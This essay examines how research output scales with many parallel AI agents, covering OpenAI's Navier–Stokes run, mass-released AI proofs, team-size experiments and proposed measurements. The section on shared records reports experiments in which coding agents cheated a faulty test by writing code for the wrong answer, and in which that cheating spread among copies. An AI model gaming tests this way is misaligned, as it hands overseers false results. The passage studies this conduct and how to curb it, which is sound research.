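The agents did about a thousand years of research on Navier–Stokes in less than four days, if a day of a researcher's work is equivalent to half a million tokens, as Chan and colleagues estimate. A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed a century to write as much. Using so many agents made the work far faster if most of what they wrote was necessary, but a few hundred might have finished almost as soon if most of it was duplication.

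The agents seem to have avoided the communication burden that Brooks described. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. Ten thousand agents form 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at least 94 percent of the pairs never exchanged any. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that groups of agents pooled their insights instead.

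To measure λ, OpenAI would have needed to run smaller groups on the same problem and keep the model the same. But partway through the run it switched to a version with more training, so some of the progress may have come from more capable agents.

Outside work may have helped too. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just found a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations, a result that many in the field saw as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method. Even without any details, a company can use a rumour that a problem has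 been solved to decide where to spend its computing power.

In November, Alpöge, working alone with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Such results therefore don't always require a huge team.

### Proofs that nobody has read

The hundreds of proofs released in one day in October overwhelmed mathematicians in one sense, as we would expect if attention limits science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is even to approximate the best solution to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

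Mathematicians normally need readers to check a proof, but Lean can check it instead. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The AI researchers also did not have to wait for people before building on one another's work. One of the papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other results from the same release. People will still have to understand the proofs to use the ideas themselves, and Aaronson expects they would find many uses if they did.

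Few fields have anything like Lean. A biologist with 372 new hypotheses has no program that can say which are true.

### Tests that vary the team

The mathematics results came without comparison groups. Controlled tests of agent teams exist, but the tasks are much smaller.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. In some teams the agents worked separately, while in others they reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can look into costs, revenues and competitors separately, the best teams did about 80 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did worse than a single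 agent, by up to 70 percent.

Because the budget was fixed, these figures show what happens when a company divides the same computing power among more agents. A company that increased its budget to add agents would do better on divisible tasks, but would still gain little on tasks that require a long chain of steps.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varies the number of agents, though the task is building web applications, not research. The tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. If all agents write at the same speed and at the same time, tokens per agent roughly measure how long the job takes, so a team of about eight would also finish fastest.

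Suppose the extra tokens come from coordination, and every pair of agents that has to coordinate uses the same number of them. If the job finishes fastest with eight agents, each pair must use 1/32 as many tokens as the job itself. Eight agents would then finish 4.3 times as fast as one while using almost twice as many tokens in total, and sixteen would finish only 3.4 times as fast as one. These numbers depend on the assumption about pairs, and a team with a better structure, like OpenAI's groups, could grow much larger before slowing down.

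In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a task closer to research. He gave eight agents one AI chip each and asked them to improve the training of a small language model. They worked independently in one arrangement and under a "chief scientist" agent in another. Neither arrangement worked well, because the agents had poor ideas, though they carried out experiments competently. One agent reported that a larger network gives better results, which is true of almost any network that also gets more training time.

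Karpathy then simplified the job in a project called autoresearch. A single agent changes the training program, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model improves. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

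Engineers at the software company SkyPilot gave one such agent 16 chips. In eight hours it ran about 910 experiments and reached a result that would have taken 72 hours with a single chip, according to their simulation. A ninefold speedup from 16 times as many chips corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8. That is encouraging for running many experiments at once, but only one agent was deciding which to run.

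### How a shared record spreads cheating

Copies that can read one another's work can also repeat one another's mistakes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code always failed it. An agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

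In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, none of it labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Without warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share of cheaters was 12 percent after three rounds.

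No honest program could pass the test, which made cheating unusually tempting, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the model, but a company that runs thousands of copies of a susceptible model could get the same false result from most of them.

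Such a company could reduce cheating by replacing its researchers at no cost, which human teams cannot do. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent.

### The two measurements Trammell proposes

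Trammell first proposes giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of agents and comparing how far they get in a fixed period. One candidate is training NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible, which programmers already compete to do. The results would show at what point additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how much better coordination tools would shift that point.

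If the groups all worked for the same fixed period, the organisers could mistake harder problems for crowding. Suppose there is no crowding, and one agent doubles the efficiency of training in a week. If each further doubling takes twice as much work as the last, 100 agents would manage about 6.7 doublings in the same week. Anyone who compared 6.7 with 1 would estimate λ at 0.41, although its true value is 1. The organisers could avoid this error by recording when each group reaches its first doubling, because 100 agents would get there 100 times as fast as one. Vaid's results suggest that they should also score the groups on a test that the agents can't see or change.

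The other proposal is to check whether researchers could have found past improvements at the same time. For NanoGPT, someone could add each improvement to the original program by itself. Those that still help did not need the earlier ones. Suppose there are 40 improvements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before contains eight. If people found the 40 one at a time, at equal intervals, unlimited researchers could have been at most five times as fast.

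Karpathy reported that the roughly 20 changes from autoresearch worked together and also helped larger models, which hints that many could have been found in any order. The limit on parallel research may still be tighter than this suggests, because a researcher may need to see one improvement work before thinking of the next, even if the second would have worked without the first.

None of the work above counts as either test. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes with no smaller group for comparison, Vaid measured cheating in the networks rather than speed, and SkyPilot added chips but no agents.
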